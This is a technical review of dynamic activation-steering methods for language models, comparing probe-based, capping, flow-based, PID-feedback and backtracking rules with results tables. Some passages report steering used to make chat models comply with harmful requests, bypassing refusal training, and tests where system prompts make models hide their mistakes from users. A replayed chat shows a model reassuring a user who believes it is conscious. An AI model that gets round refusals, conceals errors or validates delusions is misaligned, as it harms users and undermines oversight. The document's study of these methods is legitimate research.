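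In tests on Mistral 7B that combined each of four languages with either unsafe or informal answers, the rule gave the best trade-off between the wanted properties and fluency in most combinations. The competing schedules used their best fixed strengths, so the rule's advantage was not simply due to poor tuning of the alternatives. Even so, the evidence comes from one model and automatic classifiers, and the fluency measure is doubtful. It is based on how surprising an answer is to the same model when its prompt contains examples of the wanted behaviour, so lower is better. In the desert example, the fluent English answer scored 26.75 above the reference answer, while the Italian nonsense scored only 5.09 above it. The measure partly rewards being in the right language, which the classifiers already check.

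This rule needs no probe, but it does need extra passes through the model. As the formula is written, each token takes an unsteered pass, a full-strength pass for each property, and a final pass at the chosen strengths. The divergence measures how much steering would change the prediction, not whether the change would be an improvement. If full-strength steering makes the prediction much worse at some token, the divergence is large and the rule steers strongly there, restrained only by the limit of 2.

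### Moving only as far as a target

A third kind of rule sets the token's final reading instead of the size of the push. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests two rules of this kind against uniform steering, which is there called Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC). Both steer only tokens whose reading r = h·v is below a probe's decision boundary m, and both take v from the probe's weights, scaled to length one. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP), the probe-boundary rule from the first section, applies

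h' = h + (s − r)·v, with s = μ₊ + α·σ₊

where μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the readings for the wanted behaviour. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) instead applies

h' = h + 2α·(m − r)·v

With α = 1, this reflects the reading across the boundary, so a token below the boundary moves in proportion to its distance from it.

The table compares the rules on the toy model from the first section, giving the reading after steering for three tokens. The boundary is 2, and the wanted examples have a mean reading of 2.4. The probe-scaled rule uses α = 2 and a probability of sigmoid(4·(r − 2)). The last row is a floor, which raises any reading below 2 to 2.

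| Rule | Reading 1.0 | Reading 1.9 | Reading 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, α = 2 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Probe-scaled | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| StTP, target 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| StMP, α = 1 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Floor at 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The targets in the experiments were much further out. For honesty, StTP worked best at α = 36, which sets the target 36 standard deviations above the mean of the honest examples. The researchers computed that standard deviation from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens. StMP worked best at α = 4, which moves a token to seven times as far above the boundary as it was below it. In the toy model, a reading of 1.0 would become 9.0. These rules leave aligned tokens unchanged, but they do not move the others into the normal range.

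The tests used system prompts that told a model to hide its own mistakes from a user or to be dismissive towards someone in distress. The researchers built the vectors from 50 examples of each situation and tested them on another 112 examples of the first and 40 of the second. A judge model scored responses from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, and separately for coherence. For each method, the researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the highest honesty or compassion score while keeping at least 90% of the coherence of a well-behaved model. The table gives the honesty or compassion score, then the coherence score.

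| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B, honesty | Llama 3.3 70B, compassion | Qwen3.6 27B, honesty | Qwen3.6 27B, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, unsteered | 93 / 95 | 81 / 94 | 94 / 95 | 83 / 95 |
| Malicious prompt, unsteered | 24 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 31 / 94 | 20 / 91 |
| SwFC, all tokens | 75 / 89 | 78 / 87 | 80 / 93 | 71 / 95 |
| StTP, all tokens | 77 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 66 / 92 | 77 / 95 |
| StMP, all tokens | 62 / 89 | 71 / 95 | 54 / 93 | 78 / 95 |
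| SwFC, answer only | 38 / 91 | 62 / 93 | 45 / 91 | 60 / 93 |
| StTP, answer only | 42 / 89 | 62 / 94 | 47 / 92 | 58 / 94 |
| StMP, answer only | 42 / 91 | 62 / 94 | 39 / 93 | 58 / 95 |

The selective rules did not consistently restore the wanted behaviour better than uniform steering. They scored 6 and 7 points higher than uniform steering on Qwen's compassion test, but on Qwen's honesty test StTP scored 14 points lower and StMP 26 points lower. Single answers were similarly coherent, except that StMP did better on Llama's compassion test.

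The lower half of the table matters more for dynamic steering. "All tokens" includes the prompt, and steering only the answer's tokens lowered StTP's honesty score on Llama from 77 to 42. Most of the recovered honesty therefore came from steering the prompt's tokens during prefill, before the model had written anything. The researchers' explanation is that this weakens the malicious instructions themselves.

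The selective rules did better in long conversations. Over ten turns with a simulated user in distress, answers under uniform steering gradually became less coherent and more repetitive. The share of repeated 4-grams within answers rose from about 4% to about 18%. It rose less with StTP and stayed stable with StMP.

They also reduced general ability less than SwFC did, except for StTP with honesty steering. Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering. With compassion steering, it scored 82.1% under StMP, 78.3% under StTP and about 75% under SwFC. With honesty steering, it scored 78.9% under StMP, about 69% under SwFC and 65.8% under StTP. Many tokens in ordinary exam questions had readings below or near the honesty boundary, so StTP moved them to its distant target, whereas StMP moved those near the boundary only a little. A rule of this kind preserves ability only if neutral text falls on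 the safe side of its boundary, which has to be checked for each model and trait.

At run time both rules need one inner product per token and the stored boundary, and StTP also needs the stored target.

### Capping

In activation capping, the boundary and the target are the same value. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use it to keep chat models in their usual role of helpful assistant. They had models answer questions as 275 different characters, such as a reviewer, a ghost or a pirate, and subtracted the average activation of the role-playing answers from that of the ordinary ones. The result is a direction v that points towards the assistant role. The update is

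h' = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the reading h·v is at or above the threshold τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is lower, the update raises it, to exactly τ when v has length one, so the "cap" is actually a lower limit. Capping a single layer had too little effect, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

They set τ at the 25th percentile of readings in a collection of 912,000 answers, most of them given in character. The average reading of an ordinary assistant answer lies near the same value, so the cap acts routinely, raising the readings of ordinary answers that fall below it.

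In a test on 1,100 harmful requests that first asked the model to adopt a persona, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. It did not lower performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The layers and threshold were chosen using these same tests, so results on new requests may be somewhat worse.

They also replayed whole conversations with capping switched on. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen originally told the user they were not losing touch with reality, but gave measured replies with capping on. The user's messages were the same in both runs, so the replay does not show how a real user would have responded to the changed answers.

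Distance from the assistant role only roughly predicts harmful answers. Lu and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between distance from the role in one turn and harmful answers in the next. The angel and demon personas lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. A cap pushes both back by about the same amount, which is a drawback for anyone who wants harmless fiction.

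*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages. In languages where a model's ordinary activations already lie below the English threshold, the cap alters normal answers. Capping takes as little computation at run time as the other target rules, but it needs a suitable threshold for each capped layer and, it seems, for each language.

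### Computing a new displacement for each token

All the rules so far choose how far to move along a direction prepared in advance. Flow-based Activation Steering (FLAS), which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, introduce, trains a small network to compute the direction as well. Its input includes a written description c of the wanted concept, so one network can serve many concepts. The network outputs a velocity u, the direction and speed at which the activation should move, and the software applies it in N short steps:

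hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N)·u(hₖ, kT/N, c)

The first activation, h₀, is unsteered, and the last, h_N, goes to the next layer. The total time T acts as the steering strength. If the velocity were a constant u, the steps would add up to h₀ + T·u, which is static steering with α = T. But the network recomputes the velocity after each step, separately for each token, so the path from h₀ to h_N can curve.

The network is a single transformer block that attends to the concept description and the activations of earlier tokens. Jin and colleagues trained it on prompts paired with answers that express a given concept, and left the language model unchanged. They varied T between 0.5 and 2 during training so that users could adjust it later. An extra penalty kept the velocities for different concepts from pointing in the same direction. For Gemma 2 2B, the block has 97.6 million trained parameters, which makes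 FLAS closer to a trained add-on module than to a steering vector.

The evaluation used AxBench, a benchmark of thousands of concepts. A judge model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is their harmonic mean. The table gives results for concepts the network had not seen in training. HyperSteer is an earlier method that also generates steering vectors from descriptions.

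| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS, T = 2 | 1.015 | 1.113 |

A static difference-in-means vector scored only 0.178 and 0.322, even on concepts it was built for. FLAS clearly beats prompting on the smaller model. On the larger one its lead is 0.022, less than half the margin of error that Jin and colleagues report for FLAS on the smaller model. The comparison is also inexact. AxBench's list of unseen concepts is not public, so Jin and colleagues drew their own sample of 100, but they took the other methods' scores from earlier papers.

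They conclude that effective steering has to change direction over several steps and vary from token to token. The evidence for using several steps is good. On the smaller model, one step scored 0.837, two scored 0.970 and three scored 1.015, with no significant gain from more. The early steps also pointed in quite different directions from the later ones.

The evidence that varying the displacement between tokens helps is weaker. FLAS does move different tokens in different directions, since their displacements had an average cosine similarity of 0.294, where a static vector would give 1. But Jin and colleagues did not test a version that applies the same displacement to every token, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the variation.

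At run time, FLAS encodes the concept description once. For each new token, it then makes N passes through the extra block, using the activations of the current and earlier tokens at the steered layer. The displacement changes at each token, but the overall strength, T, is still set beforehand. Jin and colleagues used T = 2 for every concept and every token.

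## Using feedback from the text generated so far

Several groups have borrowed methods from feedback control in engineering. These methods measure the gap between a target and the model's current or recent state, then use that gap to set the next edit. A rule that sets each edit from the current activation alone does not track whether its earlier edits worked.

The standard tool is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It compares a measured value with a target, the setpoint, and calls the difference the error e. At step k its output is

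u(k) = K_p·e(k) + K_i·Σ e(j) + K_d·(e(k) − e(k−1))

where the sum runs over all earlier steps and the three constants K are the gains. In a car's cruise control, the proportional term opens the throttle further the more the speed falls short of the setpoint. On a hill this is not enough. At exactly the right speed the error is zero, so the term gives no throttle and the car slows down. It settles a little below the setpoint, and the remaining gap is the steady-state error.

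The integral term adds up past errors, so the throttle keeps opening until the car reaches the setpoint. It can also push the car past the setpoint, because the sum takes time to fall. The derivative term limits this overshoot by reducing the throttle when the error is shrinking quickly. If the errors at three successive steps are 3, 2 and 1, and the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.5, then the three terms at the third step are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so the output is 1.

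In a language model, the next step can be the next layer or the next token, and these give very different kinds of feedback.

### Feedback across layers

In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Nguyen, Vu and colleagues introduce PID Steering, which treats the model's layers as the steps of a feedback loop. The error at layer k is the difference in means between the wanted and the unwanted examples. Static steering adds a constant multiple of this error, so they argue that Activation Addition and similar methods are proportional controllers and have the same weakness.

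To show this, they approximate how the average error passes from one layer to the next:

e(k+1) = A·(e(k) − u(k)) + w

A describes how the layer transforms a small change in its input, and w is a disturbance that arises because examples react differently. If A and w are single numbers, say A = 0.9 and w = 0.1, proportional control with K_p = 0.5 settles at an error of 0.1/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.18. Raising K_p to 1 still leaves an error of 0.1. An integral term can supply a correction even when the current error is zero, so it can cancel the part of the disturbance that an edit can reach.

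The argument fits some methods better than others. Mean-AcT, one of the methods it covers, uses feedback when it computes its vectors one layer at a time, because it measures the gap at each layer after steering the layers below. A vector that developers measure once in an unsteered model and add at one layer does not respond to anything, so calling it a controller is mostly an analogy.

PID Steering computes its vectors layer by layer in the same way and adds the other two terms. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations for 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, and percentage accuracy on MMLU.

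| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.17 / 13.98 / 53.1 | 5.80 / 9.06 / 65.3 |
| Mean-AcT, each layer measured unsteered | 1.12 / 14.53 / 51.7 | 1.78 / 9.36 / 64.4 |
| Mean-AcT, layer by layer | 0.68 / 14.92 / 51.8 | 1.21 / 9.83 / 64.2 |
| PID Steering | 0.51 / 15.22 / 51.3 | 0.72 / 9.56 / 64.5 |

PID Steering gives the lowest toxicity on both models. On Gemma, however, more of the improvement came from measuring layer by layer than from adding the integral and derivative terms. On both models, the improvement from adding those terms is about the size of the reported spread between runs or smaller.

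In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues steered chat models to comply with harmful requests. On seven ordinary models, PID Steering raised the success rate by 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points over the plain difference in means. The test used about a hundred prompts, a fifth of the AdvBench collection of harmful requests, so most of these increases amount to one or two prompts. The success rate rose much more, from 11.9% to 34.8%, on a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra training to keep refusing beyond its first few words. When they varied the controller gains, the integral term had most of the effect, and a small derivative term helped mainly where the integral gain was high.

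PID Steering computes all its errors from training prompts. It then applies the same vectors at every token, whatever the model has written so far. The regulation takes place before deployment and serves to produce better static vectors, although Eshraghi and colleagues describe the method as regulating the steering strength at every token.

### Feedback along the sequence

A controller can respond to the text only if its steps are tokens. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests feedback both across layers (spatial PID) and across generation steps (temporal PID) on a model that composes music. The method steers through a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the strongest features at each step and sets the rest to zero, so a weak push has no effect. An integral term can overcome this. While the measured activation stays near zero and the setpoint gradually rises, the integral term accumulates the error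 and increases the steering strength until the feature is strong enough to be kept.

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues similarly that, in models that control robots, a constant edit works poorly for properties such as speed and smoothness, because the right correction depends on how far the movement has already strayed. One of the paper's targets is to raise something to twice its initial height, and height can be measured directly.

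Text has no such gauge, so *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi et al.) uses the model's own activation as the measurement. It also keeps the steering strength fixed and uses feedback only to choose which tokens to steer within a budget.

Their simpler gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), has no memory. It takes the reading s = h·u, where u is the steering vector v, with its sign reversed if the aim is to suppress a behaviour. A higher reading therefore always means closer to the goal. The gate is

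m = 1 if s ≤ τ, otherwise 0

For a budget of 20%, τ is set so that a fifth of the tokens have readings below it. This is done with steering switched on because each edit raises later readings, so a threshold chosen on unsteered text would open the gate too rarely.

Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds the memory. At each token it makes four calculations:

ŝₜ = (sₜ − μ)/σ

eₜ = s* − ŝₜ

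ēₜ = (1 − β)·ēₜ₋₁ + β·eₜ, starting from ē₀ = 0

pₜ = p₀ + κ_p·eₜ + κ_i·ēₜ, limited to between 0 and 1

The first line standardises the reading using the mean μ and standard deviation σ from a calibration set, so ŝ = 1 means alignment is one standard deviation above the calibration mean. The second gives the error relative to the setpoint s*. The third is a leaky integral, a running average in which old errors fade. The last gives the probability of steering this token, and the software draws a random number to decide. The gains κ_p and κ_i weight the current error and the running average, and there is no derivative term. The constant p₀ sets the overall rate, and Eshraghi and colleagues adjust it until the gate meets its budget.

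### How much the memory adds

The experiments used κ_p = 1.0, κ_i = 0.2, β = 0.2 and s* = 0.75. The example below applies these values to two answers that have the same reading at the fifth token. Answer A is on target except at that token, while answer B is off target throughout. The readings are invented and do not respond to steering, which would raise the later ones in a real run. The value of p₀ is −0.4, which gives a budget of about half when readings centre on the calibration mean.

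| Token | A: ŝ | A: ē | A: p | B: ŝ | B: ē | B: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.404 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.423 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.443 | 0.439 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.380 | 0 | 0.504 | 0.451 |

At token 5, both answers have an error of 0.75, so the current error adds the same amount to each one's probability of being steered. The running error adds 0.03 for A and 0.10 for B. The software therefore has a 38% chance of steering A, the dip, and a 45% chance of steering B, the drift. If B never recovered, its probability would level off at 50%.

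The memory therefore makes only a modest correction in the intended direction. Eshraghi and colleagues derive a general version of this comparison. With their gains, an error that stays at size e eventually adds 1.2·e to the steering probability, while an error of the same size that changes sign at every token adds or subtracts about 1.02·e. The persistent error thus gets 17% more weight than the alternating one.

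The controller's memory is also short. An error's weight in the running average shrinks by a fifth with each new token, so the average covers roughly the last five tokens. The controller can therefore register drift that lasts for a phrase, but it can't distinguish a paragraph that drifts throughout from one that drifts only in its last few words.

### What the stability proof assumes

A gate that responds to its own effects could oscillate. It steers, the reading jumps, it stops, the reading falls back, and it steers again. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS avoids this if the readings follow a linear model:

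ŝₜ₊₁ = φ·ŝₜ + (1 − φ)·b + g·mₜ + noise

Here φ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the share of the current reading that carries over to the next token. The level to which unsteered text returns is b, and g is the amount by which steering one token raises the next reading. The loop is stable if

0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ g·κ_i < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β, where a = φ − g·κ_p

The average error then converges to a fixed value and its variance stays bounded. With the gains used in the experiments, the first condition implies the second and reduces to g ≤ φ. This means the number of standard deviations by which steering a token raises the next reading must not exceed the fraction of a reading that carries over.

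Stability doesn't mean that the controller reaches its setpoint. In the linear model, the error settles at

e = [(1 − φ)(s* − b) − g·p₀] / [1 − φ + g(κ_p + κ_i)]

If φ = 0.6, g = 0.5, and b and p₀ are both zero, the error without feedback is 0.75. Proportional control alone reduces it to 0.33, and adding the leaky integral reduces it to 0.30. An ordinary integral would remove the error entirely, but the leaky integral gradually discounts past errors, so its correction would fade if the current error reached zero.

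Eshraghi and colleagues never measure φ or g, so it is unknown whether the two models in their experiments, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, meet the condition. The constants should not be hard to estimate. One could steer tokens at random and fit each reading to the previous reading and to whether the software had steered that token. The condition is sufficient to prevent oscillation but not necessary, so a model that failed it would not necessarily oscillate. The possible harm is also limited, because at worst the gate would swing between steering every token and steering none.

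The proof also requires the formula for pₜ to give values strictly between 0 and 1, so that the limits never apply. The chosen gains make this doubtful. With κ_p = 1, the probability goes from 0 to 1 as the reading falls by about one standard deviation. If readings during generation follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation as in calibration, at most 38% of tokens fall within a band of that width. On the rest, CLABS would steer with certainty or not at all, much like CFP with a threshold that shifts slightly with recent history.

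A deeper problem is that the proof doesn't fit the gate's purpose. Eshraghi and colleagues point out that if every edit moved alignment by the same amount, any way of distributing a fixed budget of edits would produce the same average behaviour. Their linear model makes this assumption by using a single g for all tokens. The model can give some reason to think feedback won't cause problems, but evidence that choosing tokens by their readings is worthwhile has to come from the experiments.

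### Comparing gates at equal budgets

Eshraghi and colleagues compared six gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering at layer 16 in both. They used the same three tasks (less toxicity, more fear and more sadness) as in their tests of random gates. The gates differed only in which tokens they steered. On 300 test prompts per task, each gate steered a share of tokens within 0.04 of its target.

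One alternative was the random gate. Two more used entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. One steered tokens that followed an uncertain prediction, and the other steered when uncertainty had just risen. The rationale for both is that steering has the most influence where the model is uncertain. The entropy signal comes from Sparse Inference-time Alignment, a 2026 method that also uses a learned scoring model and a search over several samples, so the results test the signal and not the whole method. The last alternative steered the tokens that the sparse autoencoder represents most accurately.

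CFP and CLABS produced the largest behavioural shift in all six pairings of model and task. At the smallest token budgets, their shift was two to three times that of the random and entropy gates. On the emotion tasks, steering about half the tokens with CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token. The gates' results converged as the budget grew, because they then steered mostly the same tokens. Earlier tests of selective gates lacked this control, which shows that the choice of tokens matters when few may be steered. Uncertainty about the next token, which the entropy gate uses, was a poor guide to which tokens to steer.

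As a safeguard, all the gates kept the steered activation's projection onto v between 0 and 40, which may have widened the gap. When the aim is to reduce toxicity, steering can't lower a projection that is already near zero much further, so a random gate uses part of its budget on tokens whose activations hardly change.

To measure quality, Eshraghi and colleagues applied the same steering while the models answered 200 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. Two judge models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each answer with the unsteered one. The table gives the results for Gemma with the vector that reduces toxicity.

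| Gate | Budget | Win rate (%), GPT-5 mini / Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity | Rep-3 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 | – | 23.0 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Every token | 1.0 | 43.2 / 44.9 | 41.2 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Random | 0.5 | 50.1 / 52.3 | 30.2 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| High entropy | 0.5 | 54.0 / 54.0 | 28.1 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Rising entropy | 0.5 | 50.8 / 55.0 | 29.4 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Accurate autoencoder | 0.5 | 53.4 / 54.7 | 27.0 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
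| CFP | 0.5 | 57.1 / 56.4 | 24.5 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| CLABS | 0.5 | 56.2 / 55.6 | 23.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Steering every token nearly doubles perplexity, while CLABS with a budget of one half leaves it almost unchanged. The pattern is similar for Llama, where perplexity is 21.4 without steering, 36.9 with every token steered, and 22.3 with CLABS.

These figures may overstate the advantage of CFP and CLABS. They come from answers to ordinary instructions, not from continuations of toxic prompts, and Eshraghi and colleagues report what share of tokens each gate steered for the behavioural tests only. If they kept the settings calibrated on toxic prompts, the gates that respond to alignment would open less often on harmless text, while a random gate would still steer half of it. Part of the advantage in fluency would then come from steering less, which could be useful in practice, but the comparison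 would not be between methods that apply the same amount of steering.

The win rates also need careful interpretation because both models are base models, which continue text and aren't trained to answer requests. When asked how to become an author, unsteered Gemma wrote as someone who didn't know how to get published and asked what the steps were. Comparing two such replies reveals little about how steering affects a useful assistant. The advantage over no steering also disappeared on the emotion tasks. With fear steering on Gemma at a budget of one half, both judges preferred the unsteered answers. CLABS won 44.6% and 46.2% of comparisons, and CFP won 46.9% and 46.8%.

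None of the tests checks whether answers are true. One sample answer, which Eshraghi and colleagues present as direct and informative, includes the claim that the thirteen original American colonies were named after the British monarchs who ruled them, which is wrong for most of the colonies. The unsteered model's answer contained the same error, so steering did not cause it. But if steering did introduce such an error, neither the judges' preferences nor the fluency scores would reliably reveal it.

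All methods, including the unsteered baseline, also used a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the probability of tokens that the model has already produced. Excessive steering often causes repetition, so the penalty probably hides some of the damage. The ranking of the gates is still fair because they all used the penalty, but the absolute figures are a poor guide to how a system without it would perform.

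### Separating the two feedback terms

To find out which part of CLABS matters, Eshraghi and colleagues ran it on Gemma with one or both feedback terms removed. Removing both leaves a random gate. Each version had a budget of one half and generated up to 64 tokens after a toxic prompt.

| Version | Fall in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 8.4 |
| No feedback | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running error only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
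| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

This is cleaner evidence than the AlpacaEval results, because the perplexity is measured on the same kind of text that the gates were calibrated on. Feedback doubles the drop in toxicity at the same budget and brings perplexity closer to its unsteered level. Most of the gain comes from the current error, which increases the drop from 0.12 to 0.21. Adding the memory increases it by another 0.03, little more than the 0.02 spread between runs. This agrees with the worked example, in which the running error changed the steering probability by only a few percentage points.

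CFP and CLABS are also close in the other results. In the AlpacaEval test on Gemma, CLABS had slightly lower perplexity at every budget, though the differences were smaller than the reported spread, and CFP usually had slightly higher win rates. Eshraghi and colleagues recommend CLABS for tight budgets and the simpler CFP for larger ones. CLABS adds only a few arithmetic operations per token, so even a small benefit may justify it.

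The size of these effects also depends heavily on the set-up, which can evidently matter as much as a better gate. In the group's earlier paper on random gates, steering a random half of Gemma's tokens lowered the toxicity score by 0.237, about as much as CLABS does here and twice as much as the version without feedback. The two papers differ in details such as output length, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

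The longest outputs in these tests were 256 tokens, and the behavioural tests used at most 128. A controller with memory should have its clearest advantage in long answers, where the text has time to drift and be corrected. The controller's memory covered only about five tokens and the answers ran to a paragraph or two, so the experiments leave that advantage largely untested.

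## Discarding and regenerating tokens after a late detection

The gates and controllers described so far can only affect tokens that the model has not yet generated, which is often too late. In the answer "If you swallow gum it stays in your stomach for seven years", a probe may not clearly detect the false claim until only the full stop is left to steer. If the answer continues, later tokens attend to the false claim like any other part of the context. Backtracking deletes the last few tokens and generates replacements under steering.

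### How one error leads to another

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked long answers claim by claim. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, and the ratio rose with model size. The effect also appeared within answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so difficult topics alone don't explain it.

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested whether an early error leads to later ones. They replaced the first wrong fact in 111 faulty answers with the correct one and had the models continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well, so the improvement did not depend on the replacement being true. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got only 2 of the 111 items right. Removing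 an error can therefore reduce later errors, but a model can't regenerate a fact it hasn't learned. These questions concerned obscure facts. Backtracking probably works better on popular misconceptions, where the model may also have learned the truth.

The model's uncertainty about its next token signals an error only briefly. Chakrabarti found that it jumps at the first unsupported claim but loses half of that rise within one token. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) similarly reports that measures based on output probabilities detected the first token of a false passage fairly well, with a score of about 0.8 where chance is 0.5, but did little better than chance on the tokens after it. A probe that reads activations has more information, but it may still need several words to detect an error.

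### Backtracking step by step

In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) combine probes with backtracking in a method called Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB). They train one probe per attention head on questions paired with true or false answers, using the head's activation at the answer's last token. They keep the 24 heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out data. Each probe's weights θ also serve as the steering vector for its head.

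After generating token j, the software averages the selected probes' estimates that the answer is false:

dⱼ = average of (1 − sigmoid(θ·xⱼ))

where xⱼ is a head's output at that token. If dⱼ is above a threshold β, the software deletes the last ten tokens and sets the strength to

r = α·dⱼ

FASB then generates the rest of the answer with r·θ added to the output of each selected head. The checks start at the tenth token and stop after the first deletion, so FASB backtracks at most once per answer and the strength stays fixed afterward.

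In the example below, the readings are invented, each word counts as one token, and the settings are the best ones for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, α = 60 and β = 0.4.

| Tokens | Text | d | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | If you swallow gum it stays in your stomach | – | No check |
| 10 | for | 0.32 | Continue |
| 11 | seven | 0.38 | Continue |
| 12 | years | 0.55 | Delete tokens 3–12 |

Only "If you" remains. The software resumes with a strength of 60 × 0.55 = 33, and the model might now write "If you swallow gum it passes through your body in a few days". Deleting only five tokens would have left "If you swallow gum it stays in", which already commits the sentence to the myth. Cheng and colleagues tried deleting 2, 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and scores generally rose with the number of tokens deleted.

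In an ordinary transformer, the software can delete tokens simply by cutting the KV cache back to the last token worth keeping. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) uses the same step without steering, in models that describe images. When a check rejects the name of an object, the software crops the cache to just before that word, bans the word and its synonyms, and resumes generation. A ban suits a single wrong noun, but a model can express the same false claim in many ways, which is a reason to steer instead.

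Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5, also have layers that compress all earlier text into a running state, and software can't remove individual tokens from such a state. *CLOSE* (2026) keeps copies of the states from the last 16 steps and restores the one it needs. In 16 tests, the first 30 tokens generated after restoring a state were identical to those from ordinary generation.

### Results on TruthfulQA

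The table gives percentages for LLaMA2-7B-Chat. In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, MC1 is the share of questions where the model gives the best answer the highest probability, and MC2 is the share of probability it gives to true answers. SADI, a 2024 method, scales individual activation values according to the input.

| Method | Truthful | Informative | True*Info | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
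| Unsteered | 66.83 | 99.51 | 66.50 | 33.41 | 51.07 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 94.49 | 80.55 | 76.11 | 38.31 | 57.15 |
| CAST | 67.69 | 86.17 | 58.33 | 33.90 | 51.17 |
| SADI | 77.72 | 98.53 | 76.58 | 35.90 | 54.65 |
| FASB, trained probes | 93.88 | 85.81 | 80.56 | 48.71 | 66.58 |
| FASB, class averages | 88.37 | 94.98 | 83.94 | 46.14 | 64.30 |

FASB with trained probes is slightly less truthful than Inference-Time Intervention but scores higher on True*Info because it is more informative. Steering toward truthfulness still makes more answers uninformative, about one in seven compared with one in 200 from the unsteered model.

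The version in the last row needs no trained probes. It compares each head's activation with the averages for true and false answers, and steers along the difference between those averages. It scores higher on True*Info because its answers stay much more informative. Li and colleagues also preferred the difference in means. Steering along a direction that detects errors may not correct them. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models along probe directions at six strengths and corrected no false answers. However, it steered only one layer at one position, a much weaker intervention than FASB's.

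The 80.56 comes from the best settings that Cheng and colleagues tried on the same benchmark, so it probably overstates performance somewhat. Results also depend heavily on the steering strength, α. At α = 100, 97.83% of answers were truthful but only 18.51% were informative.

### Which parts of FASB matter

Cheng and colleagues also tested versions of the trained-probe method with one part changed.

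| Version | True*Info | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASB | 80.56 | 48.71 | 66.58 |
| Same strength for all flagged answers | 82.08 | 42.96 | 62.06 |
| Restart the whole answer on detection | 81.60 | 48.83 | 67.62 |
| Check the finished answer, then restart | 81.96 | 50.67 | 67.48 |
| Decide from the question alone | 72.55 | 41.86 | 59.88 |
| No backtracking | 62.11 | 35.01 | 53.55 |

Without backtracking, True*Info falls from 80.56 to below the unsteered model's 66.50. The researchers take this as proof that steering after a detection comes too late, and the size of the drop supports them. TruthfulQA answers are short, and without backtracking their first ten tokens are never steered.

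The comparison with the unsteered model is less reliable. At a threshold of 0.9, FASB should hardly ever steer, yet it scored only 54.86, and 84.35% of its answers were informative, compared with 99.51% for the unsteered model. The FASB runs seem to differ from the unsteered run in some other way, perhaps in the prompt or the answer length. If 54.86 is used as the baseline, late steering gained about 7 points and backtracking added another 18, so late steering would be weak but not harmful.

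Much of the benefit appears to come from restarting the answer. At the best threshold, 0.4, 304 of the 407 detections fell within the first ten tokens. Checks begin at the tenth token, so in those cases backtracking ten tokens deleted the whole answer so far. Restarting after every detection, or after checking the finished answer, scored slightly higher. Ten-token backtracking uses less computation than those versions but does not give better answers.

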